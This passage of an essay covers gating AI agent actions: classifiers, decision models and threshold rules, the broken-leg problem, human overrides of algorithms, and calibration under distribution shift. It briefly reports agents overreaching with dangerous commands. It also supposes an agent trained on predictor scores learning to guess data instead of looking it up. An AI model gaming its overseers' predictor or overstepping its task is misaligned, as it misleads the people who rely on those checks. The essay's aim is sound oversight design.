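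This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic suggests manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would be lower even if the agent did just as much damage.

### The agent's own judgement

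Neither of Anthropic's tests compared the classifier with the agent's self-assessment. The August study couldn't have done so, because the agent never proposed the dangerous commands.

The classifier stopped about 43 of the 52 actions the agent proposed in the March cases, so an outside model can catch some overreach that the agent's own judgement lets through. But the collection includes only cases where the agent tried something it shouldn't have. It leaves out any case where the agent considered a dangerous command but asked the user first, so it can't show how often the agent's judgement works.

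*Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses a design that could provide the missing comparison. It runs one agent, built on the model GLM-5.3-Flash, with different systems for approving its commands. Outside Claude Code, it changes only the approval step, so each system judges the same commands. One arrangement has no approver, and the agent gets a summary of its changes after every command and can undo them. A researcher could add an arrangement in which the agent states its confidence that the user would approve each command and ordinary software applies a threshold to that confidence.

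Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on the overreach cases. Anthropic suggests that leaving them out helps because the shorter record is easier to read and the agent's framing has less influence on the verdict.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that a rule should take the agent's confidence as an input. A fitted rule gives a confidence score only as much weight as past outcomes justify, while a language model that reads an explanation has to judge how reliable it is. Anthropic also removed the explanations and the tool results together, so the tool results may have caused some of the harm. But without the tool results, if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether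 the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

Auto mode is a good example of an external gate, but its classifier is a language model using judgement, not a simple statistical rule. Deciding whether "clean up the PR" covers a force-push requires reading the conversation, and an equation with four or five recorded facts couldn't do that. Auto mode is therefore not evidence for using such equations as gates.

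### Decision models

Since September 2026, several companies have launched language models that return probabilities instead of text. TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) calls it a "System One model", but most people now call these models "decision models". A developer supplies some text and one or more questions with fixed answers, and Jev gives a probability for each answer. It can judge whether a statement is true, choose from a list, or place something on a scale.

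Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) gives the example of a support ticket from a customer whose payouts keep failing. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the billing team should handle the ticket, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day, and 0.07 that the customer was asking for a refund. It answered in 0.45 seconds, while Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38 seconds to write out its answers. TypeSafe itself claims that Jev is 40 to 200 times faster than frontier language models of similar ability on such questions.

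Microsoft released a similar model, Microsoft-Decision-1, in October. In *Microsoft's new model helps AI agents judge their next move*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Microsoft built it from the open model Qwen3.5-9B and tested it on nearly 150,000 questions. By Microsoft's measurements, it was about 35 times faster than GPT-6 Sol.

Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026) describes how a decision model could control an agent. Before each action, software sends the model the user's instruction, what the agent has read, and the action it proposes. In one example, the user asks for a refund on a damaged item that cost $45, and the agent proposes to refund $450. The model answers five questions:

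1. Is the action within the scope of the task?
2. Is it destructive?
3. Does it follow instructions hidden in something the agent read?
4. Is the risk low, medium, high or critical?
5. Should the software allow the action, ask a person or block it?

Ordinary code then compares the probabilities with thresholds to decide whether to allow the action, block it or ask a person. Unlike auto mode, this gate can defer to a person on the first uncertain action.

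At Microsoft's price of $0.042 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read), a company could check 10,000 refunds for 21 cents if each check used 500 tokens. However, the $450 refund is a weak example of the method's value, because one line of code could have compared the refund with the price of the order. A decision model is more useful for facts that a program can't easily look up, such as whether the customer's message describes damage.

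Microsoft also reports that its model's answers never changed when the options were reworded, reversed or shuffled, and changed 1.3% of the time on average across a wider range of alterations. If the model is this consistent on a company's own cases, it would remove much of the inconsistency that made human experts less accurate and avoid the sensitivity to answer options that Ling and colleagues found.

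But consistent answers can still be wrong, and even a well-calibrated probability may not measure the chance that an action is right, which is what the deferral threshold applies to. A $40 refund for the $45 item could be within scope, harmless and low-risk, and still be $5 too small. A threshold of 0.95 on the "within scope" probability therefore doesn't limit the error rate to 5%. The probabilities may also be off for a particular company. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) found that answers Jev scored between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time.

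Decision models also give no reasons. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, considers them even more opaque than ordinary language models, which can justify their answers, though not always reliably. When Willison asked Jev whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "good city", it put Cupertino first and East Palo Alto last without explaining why. Similarly, a clerk who receives a deferred refund with a score of 0.62 can't tell from the score what to check. Willison concludes that users need to run their own tests, which are cheap.

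A company can avoid some of these problems by using a decision model only to supply facts. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* advises developers to ask about each factor separately and combine the answers with their own formula. Wittman's electroshock scale used the same division of work. Microsoft's fifth question, however, asks the model for an overall verdict. Instead of using that verdict, the refund company could add the answers to the first four questions to the inputs of its logistic regression.

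## When should knowledge of a special case override the rule?

Suppose a sociologist has an equation that predicts who will go to the cinema, and it gives a certain professor an 84% chance of going on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to keep predicting that he will go. Meehl discussed this situation in his 1954 book, and psychologists now use "broken-leg case" for any case with a rare, decisive fact that the rule omits.

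Agents can come across such facts too. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a batch of old invoices, and a predictor whose inputs are the type of command and the number of files gives a 97% chance that this is right. Halfway through the job, the user writes that the auditors need the invoices and withdraws permission. Or suppose the rule for refunds has no input for what the bank did, but the refund agent reads in a customer's message that the bank has already returned the money, so a refund would pay the customer twice.

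### The objection and Meehl's reply

Grove and Meehl treat the broken leg as one of the few intellectually interesting objections to statistical rules. It has five steps:

1. Some facts are so rare that the people who build a rule leave them out.
2. When one of these facts does occur, it can outweigh everything in the rule.
3. Each fact is rare, but there are many of them, so together they affect a sizeable share of cases.
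4. An expert who looks at the whole case can recognize them.
5. The expert should therefore be free to override the rule.

Grove and Meehl accept that some rare facts justify overriding the rule, and that together these facts may affect a noticeable share of cases. If there were 100 of them, each occurring independently in one case in 2,000, about 5% of cases would contain at least one. But they doubt whether experts can tell the facts that justify an override from those that only seem to.

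They argue that when an expert and a rule make different yes-or-no predictions, exactly one of them is right. An expert who was right in most of these disagreements would be more accurate than the rule overall, and the comparative studies show that experts usually aren't. For example, suppose the two disagree on 200 of 1,000 cases, and the rule gets 800 right in total while the expert gets 760. They have the same score on the cases where they agree, so the rule must have been right in 120 of the disagreements and the expert in 80.

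As Grove and Meehl acknowledge, this doesn't prove that deliberate overrides are usually wrong. In many disagreements, the expert hasn't noticed a special fact but has weighted ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. In the example, the expert might have noticed a special fact in 20 of the 200 cases and been right in 15 of them, while getting only 65 of the other 180 right. Forbidding those 20 overrides would make the expert's predictions worse. Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that experts might occasionally improve on a rule if they set a high threshold for overriding it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

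A real broken leg easily passes a high threshold because anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that a person in a hip cast can't easily go out. Parole boards and therapists are rarely as close to certain about either a fact or its effect. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a colleague is right in thinking the professor is depressed, and depressed professors go to the cinema 40% of the time. The chance that he will go then falls from 84% to about 58%. The colleague has noticed something relevant, but the professor is still more likely to go than not, as the rule predicts.

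The withdrawn permission is much more like the cast than the depression, because the agent can read the user's message, and that message determines whether the agent may delete the invoices. An agent's hunch that a customer's story sounds odd is more like the colleague's opinion.

### What happens when people override rules

In their 1989 review, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a rule find too many exceptions, so their mistaken overrides outnumber their correct ones. Economists have since studied the question using much larger sets of real decisions.

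Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined 15 firms that hired people for jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst), but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired one applicant and left a higher-rated one unhired. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

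The main measure of success was how long workers stayed, because the firms spent several weeks training each one and the median worker left after 99 days. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner: stays were 6% to 7% shorter when the exception rate was one standard deviation higher. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above average.

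The data don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be yellow applicants whom managers hired only after the green ones had turned the job down. Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at applicants whom managers passed over and hired later. Those who had lost out to a red applicant stayed longer than the red applicant did, by about 14% if they were green and about 12% if they were yellow. Green applicants who had lost out to a yellow one stayed 4% longer, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour at the firms that measured it, so managers don't seem to have accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers.

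*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and the judge could override it for any reason. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Earlier work by Kleinberg and colleagues, cited in the study, had shown that an algorithm can substantially outperform a bail judge working alone, but had not shown whether judges improve on an algorithm when they can see its advice.

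Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved after release, another instance of the selective labels problem. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the nearly random assignment of judges to cases. They estimated how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, while releasing the same share of defendants as each judge did. Matching the release rates kept judges from being counted as less accurate just because they were more lenient than the algorithm.

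Overriding the algorithm raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar-looking defendants, so their advantage probably came from information that the algorithm lacked.

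A survey of the judges gives some idea of what that information was. The more accurate judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less accurate ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted to vivid events, detaining more unrelated low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Yet they gave too little weight to the aggravating factors that pretrial officers had reported. These factors predicted misconduct well, but the algorithm didn't use them.

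Letting only the best judges override would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. The best judges were similar to the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A company can more easily measure how good its agent's overrides are, because one agent can make more decisions in a month than a judge makes in years. It would need to measure again after changing the model.

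People who misjudge their own accuracy make worse use of a rule's advice. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, and gave some of them an AI system's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than the average participant but less accurate than the best. Among equally able people, those who were one standard deviation better at judging their own accuracy gained 20% more from the AI's help. Overconfident people tend to override good advice. Agents were often badly overconfident about their own work, so they may make the same mistake.

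### Finding the cases where an expert knows more

An expert can be less accurate than a rule and still know something important that the rule doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for this and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The researchers compared doctors' decisions about whether to admit each patient with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for facts such as blood pressure and pulse.

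The score did at least as well as the doctors. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have caught 98% of the patients who needed hospital care or came to harm, compared with the doctors' 99%, and would have sent home 33% of the others, compared with the doctors' 24%. But the score doesn't account for blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse, and a doctor can ask whether a patient takes them.

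To test whether doctors were using such information, Alur and colleagues paired patients who were identical on all nine facts behind the score. If the doctors knew nothing more, swapping their decisions within a pair would improve the results about as often as it worsened them. Among 1,000 pairs, swapping would have worsened the results in 42, improved them in 2, and changed nothing in the rest. The doctors clearly had useful information, unless admission itself made urgent treatment more likely, since patients who received that treatment were counted as correctly admitted. That bias is possible, but a different specialist usually decided on the treatment.

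A company could run the same test on its agent's warnings without having to explain what the agent noticed. It would pair refund requests that had the same recorded facts, where the agent raised a concern about only one, and check which of the agent's proposals were wrong.

Extra knowledge alone doesn't justify an expert in overriding the rule. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting collapsed lungs in 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists were no better than the algorithms overall. But on the 148 X-rays where all eight algorithms predicted a collapse, the radiologists could pick out some of the false alarms. The researchers could identify this group in advance from the algorithms' agreement alone.

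The reported hit rates imply that 106 of those 148 patients really had a collapsed lung and 42 didn't. The first radiologist dismissed 18 of the 42 false alarms, but also 17 real cases. The second dismissed 20 false alarms and 29 real cases, and the third dismissed 8 false alarms and 7 real cases. So when a radiologist contradicted the algorithms, the patient had a collapsed lung about half the time. If missing a real case is as bad as 20 false alarms, letting the first radiologist cancel alarms would prevent 18 false alarms but miss 17 real cases, which is as bad as 340 false alarms. The radiologists might have done better if they could have examined the patients, but they would have needed to do much better for cancelling to be worthwhile.

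Alur and colleagues propose a more cautious way to use the expert's opinion. They fit a separate rule for each group of cases that the algorithms can't tell apart, and each rule predicts the outcome from the expert's opinion. If the opinion is uninformative in a group, its weight there falls to zero.

### Warnings and all-clears

An agent can disagree with a predictor in two ways. It can raise a warning when the predictor would let an action through but the agent has noticed a fact that makes failure certain, as it should if it learns of the bank's refund. Or it can give an all-clear when the predictor would defer but the agent has noticed a fact that makes the action certainly safe, as it might if it believes it is deleting only a test copy of a database.

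Suppose one kind of special fact occurs in 1% of cases. The agent flags 90% of those cases, but also mistakenly flags 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 cases, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 that contain the special fact and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct, even though it rarely misses a special fact.

Let π be the share of flags that are real, here 0.154, and let r be the risk of failure that the rule gives for an ordinary case. Suppose also that mistaken flags are unrelated to whether the action will fail. The risk of failure is then

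- π + (1 − π) × r after a warning, and
- (1 − π) × r after an all-clear.

If an error is as bad as 20 reviews, the agent should defer whenever the risk of error is above 5%. The rule would let through a refund with a 3% risk, but a warning raises that risk to 0.154 + 0.846 × 0.03, or about 18%. Going ahead would then be as bad as 3.6 reviews on average, while deferring requires only one, so the agent should defer even though the warning is probably mistaken.

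Now suppose the rule would send a refund to a clerk because its risk is 20%. An all-clear lowers the risk to 0.846 × 0.20, or about 17%. Going ahead would still cost as much as 3.4 reviews on average, so the agent should still defer. With these numbers, the agent's knowledge of a special case can justify adding a deferral but not cancelling one.

This suggests a one-way override. The software defers if the predictor's estimate is below the threshold or if the agent raises a warning, and it ignores any all-clear from the agent. This also makes fraud harder. A customer might falsely claim that a manager has already approved the refund, hoping the agent will treat this as decisive. If the predictor's estimate is below the threshold, the refund still goes to a clerk, even if the agent believes the claim.

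### How far the result depends on the numbers

The 5% rate of mistaken flags is an assumption, and real agents may do worse. When Wagner told models to check questions for false premises, they also challenged sound ones. The table changes one number at a time from the original example. The rule's risk for ordinary cases is again 3% before a warning and 20% before an all-clear, and the agent should defer if the resulting risk is above 5%.

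| Assumption | Share of flags that are real | Risk after a warning | Risk after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| Special facts in 0.1% of cases | 2% | 4.7% | 20% |
| Special facts in 5% of cases | 49% | 50% | 10% |
| Agent flags 20% of ordinary cases | 4% | 7% | 19% |
| Agent flags 1% of ordinary cases | 48% | 49% | 10% |
| Agent flags 0.2% of ordinary cases | 82% | 83% | 3.6% |

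Warnings justify deferring in every row except the one where special facts are extremely rare. In that row, the risk is slightly too low to justify deferring. All-clears justify going ahead only in the last row, where the agent flags one ordinary case in 500.

To justify overriding the rule, a much smaller share of warnings than of all-clears has to be real. A warning justifies deferring if at least 2% of warnings are real, so the agent could mistakenly flag up to 43% of ordinary cases. At a risk of 20%, an all-clear justifies going ahead only if at least 75% of all-clears are real, so the agent could mistakenly clear no more than about 0.3% of ordinary cases. Going ahead is easier to justify when the rule only narrowly favored deferring. At a risk of 10%, half of the all-clears would have to be real, and at 6%, one in six.

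The difference comes entirely from the cost of errors. If an error costs as much as two reviews, the threshold is a 50% risk, and warnings and all-clears are equally hard to justify. If an error costs as much as five reviews, the warning about the 3% refund no longer justifies a deferral, because an 18% risk then has an expected cost of 0.9 of a review, which is less than the cost of reviewing. A company shouldn't adopt a one-way override for easily reversed actions with cheap errors just because it works where errors are expensive.

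The calculation also assumes that a special fact is decisive. Suppose instead that when the agent correctly notices the kind of fact behind a warning, the action fails only half the time. The risk after a warning on the 3% refund is then 0.154 × 0.5 + 0.846 × 0.03, or about 10%, which is still high enough to justify deferring. Acting on an all-clear becomes even harder to justify if the fact behind it is not decisive.

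### The cost of too many deferrals

A rule that can add deferrals but never remove them gives clerks more cases to review. If 10,000 refunds each have a 3% risk apart from the special facts, the agent in the original example sends clerks 585 extra cases. Reviewing them prevents about 105 mistakes, worth 2,100 reviews, for a net gain of about 1,500 reviews. If the agent mistakenly flags 20% of ordinary cases instead, clerks get 2,070 extra cases and the net gain falls to about 900 reviews. The warnings are still worth reviewing on average, but the company may not have enough staff to review them all.

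Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might limit the number of exceptions managers can make. A company could similarly limit how many warnings the agent sends clerks each day. The agent would then have to rank its concerns, putting a withdrawn permission ahead of an oddly worded message. The limit shouldn't apply to facts as plain as a withdrawn permission, since the agent has no authority to continue without permission.

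Overworked clerks also miss more mistakes. A warning that raises the risk to 18% justifies a review only if clerks catch at least 28% of mistakes. The testers in Anthropic's study stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands.

A clerk may review a warning better than an ordinary approval request if the warning includes its reason. From "The customer says the bank has already returned the money," the clerk knows exactly what to look up, which isn't clear from a bare request to approve a $50 refund. This is a reason to require the agent to name the special fact and quote the message that contains it. The requirement would also discourage vague warnings and let the company check later which kinds of fact mattered.

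Sometimes stopping does harm. If an agent stops halfway through moving a database, customers may be unable to use the service until someone responds. In the original example, a warning isn't worth acting on if deferring is more burdensome than about 3.6 reviews. The best remedy is for the agent to look for special facts before it starts, or at points where it can stop safely.

### Turning exceptions into inputs

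A predictor that takes the agent's stated confidence as an input may already respond to a special fact. When the agent stated 97% confidence in a $50 refund, the refund rule estimated a 0.98 chance that the refund was right. If the agent reads about the bank's refund and lowers its confidence to 1%, the estimate falls to 0.62 and the refund goes to a clerk. The company doesn't need a separate override if the agent's confidence reliably falls that far. But if it falls only to 90%, the estimate stays above 0.95 and the refund goes ahead, so an explicit warning is safer.

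The same input can also let the agent give an all-clear indirectly, by stating higher confidence. The rule estimated a 0.92 chance that the $200 refund was right and sent it to a clerk. If the agent says it is 99.9% sure instead of 97%, the estimate rises to 0.98 and the refund goes ahead. The fitted weight may be sound for ordinary levels of confidence but unreliable for extreme ones, which are rare in the records. The company can prevent this by treating any stated confidence above 97% as 97%.

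A special fact that recurs often should become part of the rule. Hospitals could record whether each patient with bleeding takes blood thinners, and a refund department could check automatically for reversed bank payments. Once the rule includes the fact, the agent no longer has to notice it. This works for facts someone has already thought of, but warnings remain useful for the many that nobody has listed.

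The company can add all-clears to the rule in the same way. It can test them without risk, because the rule already sends those cases to clerks. It can record each all-clear with its reason and compare the agent's proposal with the clerk's decision. Suppose the agent often gives an all-clear because the warehouse has confirmed that a returned item arrived. If careful checks show that the agent was right in 59 such cases in a row, the number needed to support a 5% limit on errors, the company can add the warehouse's confirmation to the rule's inputs and let those refunds through.

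## Does a fitted rule survive a change of tasks or models?

A change in the tasks or in the agent can make a fitted rule wrong about thousands of cases, whereas a special fact makes it wrong about only one. This happens because the new cases differ from the ones the company used to fit the rule, a difference statisticians call distribution shift. The better comparisons with experts tested rules on new cases, but such tests give little protection against distribution shift if those cases come from the same population as the old ones.

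### Four kinds of change

Suppose the refund company starts selling furniture and gets requests for larger refunds. If requests with the same facts still succeed as often as before, only the inputs have changed, and an accurate rule needs no correction. But the rule may be inaccurate for amounts larger than those it was fitted to. For a $2,000 refund with no earlier refunds, no retries and a stated confidence of 97%, the refund rule gives an 11% chance of success, because it extends a straight line fitted to much smaller amounts. The records include no refunds that large, so the company can't use them to tell whether the true figure is 11% or 90%.

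The failure rate can also change while the failures look the same as before. For example, if the agent has always approved some false claims and a fraud ring starts submitting more claims like these, the agent will make the same kind of mistake more often.

The same facts can come to predict success differently. For example, if the company starts allowing second refunds on faulty goods, an earlier refund is no longer a warning sign, but the rule still subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds for each one. The company needs outcomes from after the change to find the right weight.

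A new version of the agent can bring all of these changes at once and also change what the agent's stated confidence means. Suppose a customer with one earlier refund requests $200, and there have been no retries. If the old version's stated confidence is 90%, the rule estimates a 0.91 chance of success and sends the request to a clerk. If the new version's stated confidence is 99% but it is no more accurate, the estimate rises to 0.96 and the refund goes ahead. Capping the stated confidence at 97% would keep the estimate at 0.94 but wouldn't stop every such error.

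Self-assessment is just as specific to a model. Yang and colleagues trained models to decide which questions to attempt. When they used a policy trained for an 8-billion-parameter model to choose questions for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share chosen exceeded the share the smaller model could solve by 11 percentage points. With the smaller model's own policy, the gap was 0.3 points.

A new version is hardest to handle if its developer has trained it to get high scores from the predictor. Each retry lowers the refund rule's estimate, so an agent rewarded for high estimates might learn to guess a missing order number instead of looking it up again. A run without retries would then be a bad sign, but the rule would still give it a higher estimate. Models do exploit poorly chosen rewards, as the small model trained on the Brier penalty alone did. The safest course is to keep the predictor's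 scores out of the agent's training. If that is impossible, the company should fit a new predictor to audited outcomes after each round of training.

### When only the success rate changes

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and gets 900 right. The predictor gives a score of 0.95 to 171 of the right actions (19%) and 9 of the wrong ones (9%). Of the 180 actions with that score, 95% are right, so the score is calibrated.

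Now suppose the agent gets only 600 of 1,000 actions right, but right and wrong actions each look the same as before. The predictor still gives 0.95 to 19% of the right actions, now 114, and to 9% of the wrong ones, now 36. Of these 150 actions, 76% are right, so a score of 0.95 now means a 76% chance of success.

The general rule uses odds, p/(1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (new success odds / old success odds).

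The overall odds of success fell from 0.9/0.1 = 9 to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the odds of success at every score are a sixth of what they were. The table shows the actual chance of success for three scores at different overall success rates, if the predictor was calibrated when the rate was 90%.

| Score | 60% succeed | 90% succeed | 97% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
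| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.997 |

Calibration therefore depends on both the predictor and the population. The AUROC is the same in all three columns because the scores separate right actions from wrong ones equally well in each. A company that monitors only AUROC would miss the change in calibration.

If one error is as bad as 20 reviews, the 36 mistakes among the 150 actions are as bad as 720 reviews, while deferring on all 150 actions would take only 150 reviews. To keep the true chance of success above 0.95, the company would need to raise the cut-off on the score to about 0.991. If the success rate rose to 97% instead, it could lower the cut-off to 0.84. An improved agent makes an old predictor defer too often, which wastes reviews but does less harm than deferring too rarely.

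### Testing decision models on new data

TypeSafe AI advertises the probabilities from its decision model, Jev, as calibrated. Molas (2026) objects in *Jev can't be calibrated* that a developer can't promise calibration on data it has never seen. If two companies send Jev the same message and the same question, both get the same probability, even if such messages are spam far more often at one company than at the other.

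A company could try to address this problem by including its own base rate in the text that Jev reads, but Jev may not use the figure properly. Molas cites a test in which Jev gave a fair coin a 92% chance of landing heads. Islam cites one with 400 rolls of a fair die, in which Jev chose the same face every time with an average probability of 83% and was right 19% of the time. These are informal stress tests, but they suggest that stating the base rate isn't enough.

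*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) measured Jev's calibration independently. The researchers had Jev read Texas police reports of road crashes and answer questions such as whether a driver had fallen asleep, then compared its probabilities with 2,416 human judgements of what the reports said. Jev identified the relevant reports well, but its average probability was 4.8%, while the true rate was 2.7%. Adding up its probabilities to count such crashes would therefore overestimate the total by about 80%.

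Islam tested the same version of Jev on banking messages and found a different error. Jev had to assign each message to one of 77 categories, and it was overconfident. Its average confidence was 88.1%, but it was right only 79.5% of the time. Its most confident answers were more reliable. It gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 100%, and 97.5% of those were right.

The two tests needed opposite corrections. On the crash reports, Jev's probabilities were too high overall but also too close to the middle, so the correction had to spread them out. On the banking messages, its confidence was too extreme, so the correction had to moderate it. Molas's argument predicts this, but the type of question may explain part of the difference, since the crash questions were true-or-false and the banking test required a choice from a long list.

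Like decision models, language models can be poorly calibrated. Rafe and Das also ran two frontier language models on the crash reports, and only one was calibrated as delivered. A company therefore has to measure calibration, because it can't infer it from the kind of model it buys. It should also check how finely the model reports its probabilities. In the crash study, Jev reported probabilities in steps of 0.01, so it can't distinguish 0.99 from the 0.9999 that deleting a database might require.

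### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented example of a fitted rule failing in new places is a logistic regression that scored every patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. Epic Systems, a hospital software vendor, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

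Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the gap came largely from how Epic defined the outcome. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and counted its onset from when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned partly to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis, which is of little use to doctors who haven't yet recognized it. So the gap was partly due to bad labels, which would have been a problem even without a change of hospital.

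Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) later separated the two problems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the original model and a new version at four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis at all of them. The original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Differences in definition can't explain that range, so the rule really did work much better in some hospitals than in others.

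The pandemic then changed the patients within each hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained about their number. The study didn't measure accuracy, and some of the additional alerts were probably correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

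The second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, lets each hospital fine-tune it on its own past patients, and all four health systems in the 2026 study did so. The new version did better than the original at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic also changed the type of model and addressed the problems with the original's method, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from local tuning.

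Even after tuning, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases than it intended. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, so false alarms remained common despite local tuning.

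Nurses noticed the extra alerts within weeks, but only a research study revealed the missed cases. Similarly, a company's clerks will tell it if its predictor starts to defer too often, but the company may not learn that the predictor defers too rarely until it audits the automatic decisions.

### Does self-assessment hold up better?

A change of tasks would count against a fitted rule only if the model's own judgement held up better. Self-assessment also gets worse on unfamiliar tasks, and it can fail with as little warning. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions about legal rulings and stated its confidence. When the right answer was not among the options, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models that answered the same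 questions. A cut-off of 0.90 on its stated confidence removed about as many of these wrong choices as a veto by a decision model. But finding that cut-off required labelled questions, so self-assessment still needed local records.

The question goes back at least to *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, a 2020 paper by Kamath, Jia and Liang that Terven and colleagues cite. Language models have changed a lot since then, and several recent studies allow a more direct comparison.

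Wagner's experiments are nearly a direct comparison. The probes that distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly were trained on one collection of questions. Wagner then applied them, without retraining, to the Reddit questions with false premises, and compared their predictions with what the models said when asked about the same questions. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Model | Probe, original questions | Probe, Reddit questions | Model asked if it can answer, Reddit | Model asked if the premise is sound, Reddit |
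|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The probes' scores fell by about 0.3 on the new questions. The models' own estimates of whether they could answer started lower but fell less, from 0.88 to 0.66 for Gemma and from 0.81 to 0.63 for Llama. The probes usually still scored slightly higher on the new questions, though often by margins that could be due to chance. A company that chose the probe for its score of 0.98 would get much worse performance than it expected, but it would seldom have done better by asking the model.

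In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared a fitted rule with raw confidence on tasks that were new to both. They turned two small Qwen models into decision models and fine-tuned them on four tasks. The raw confidence was the probability of the model's chosen option. The fitted rule was a logistic regression that combined this probability with the gap between the two likeliest options, how evenly the model spread its probability, and the number of options. For each score, they chose a threshold meant to keep the error rate among released answers below 10%. They then tested both scores on nine changed sets of questions, three times each.

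| | Qwen3-0.6B, raw confidence | Qwen3-0.6B, fitted rule | Qwen3-4B, raw confidence | Qwen3-4B, fitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 43% | 38% | 56% | 56% |
| Average error rate among released answers | 16.0% | 6.4% | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| Tests with an error rate above 10% | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The fitted rule was safer for both models, even though the two scores ranked answers almost equally well. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single threshold on raw confidence doesn't work for both tasks with 2 options and tasks with 77. The fitted rule takes the number of options as an input, so it can adjust. But its inputs came almost entirely from the model, so the result supports calibrating a model's own signals rather than replacing them.

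The advantage disappeared when the models were not fine-tuned. Saeed and colleagues found no threshold at which their full fitted rule met the 10% target, so the rule deferred on every question. Using raw confidence, the larger model answered 53% of the changed questions and stayed within the target on all nine sets. The smaller model answered 24% but exceeded the target on seven sets. The comparison was uneven because the threshold for raw confidence came from a wider range of questions, but it still shows that a fitted rule can be useless for a model whose raw confidence is already usable.

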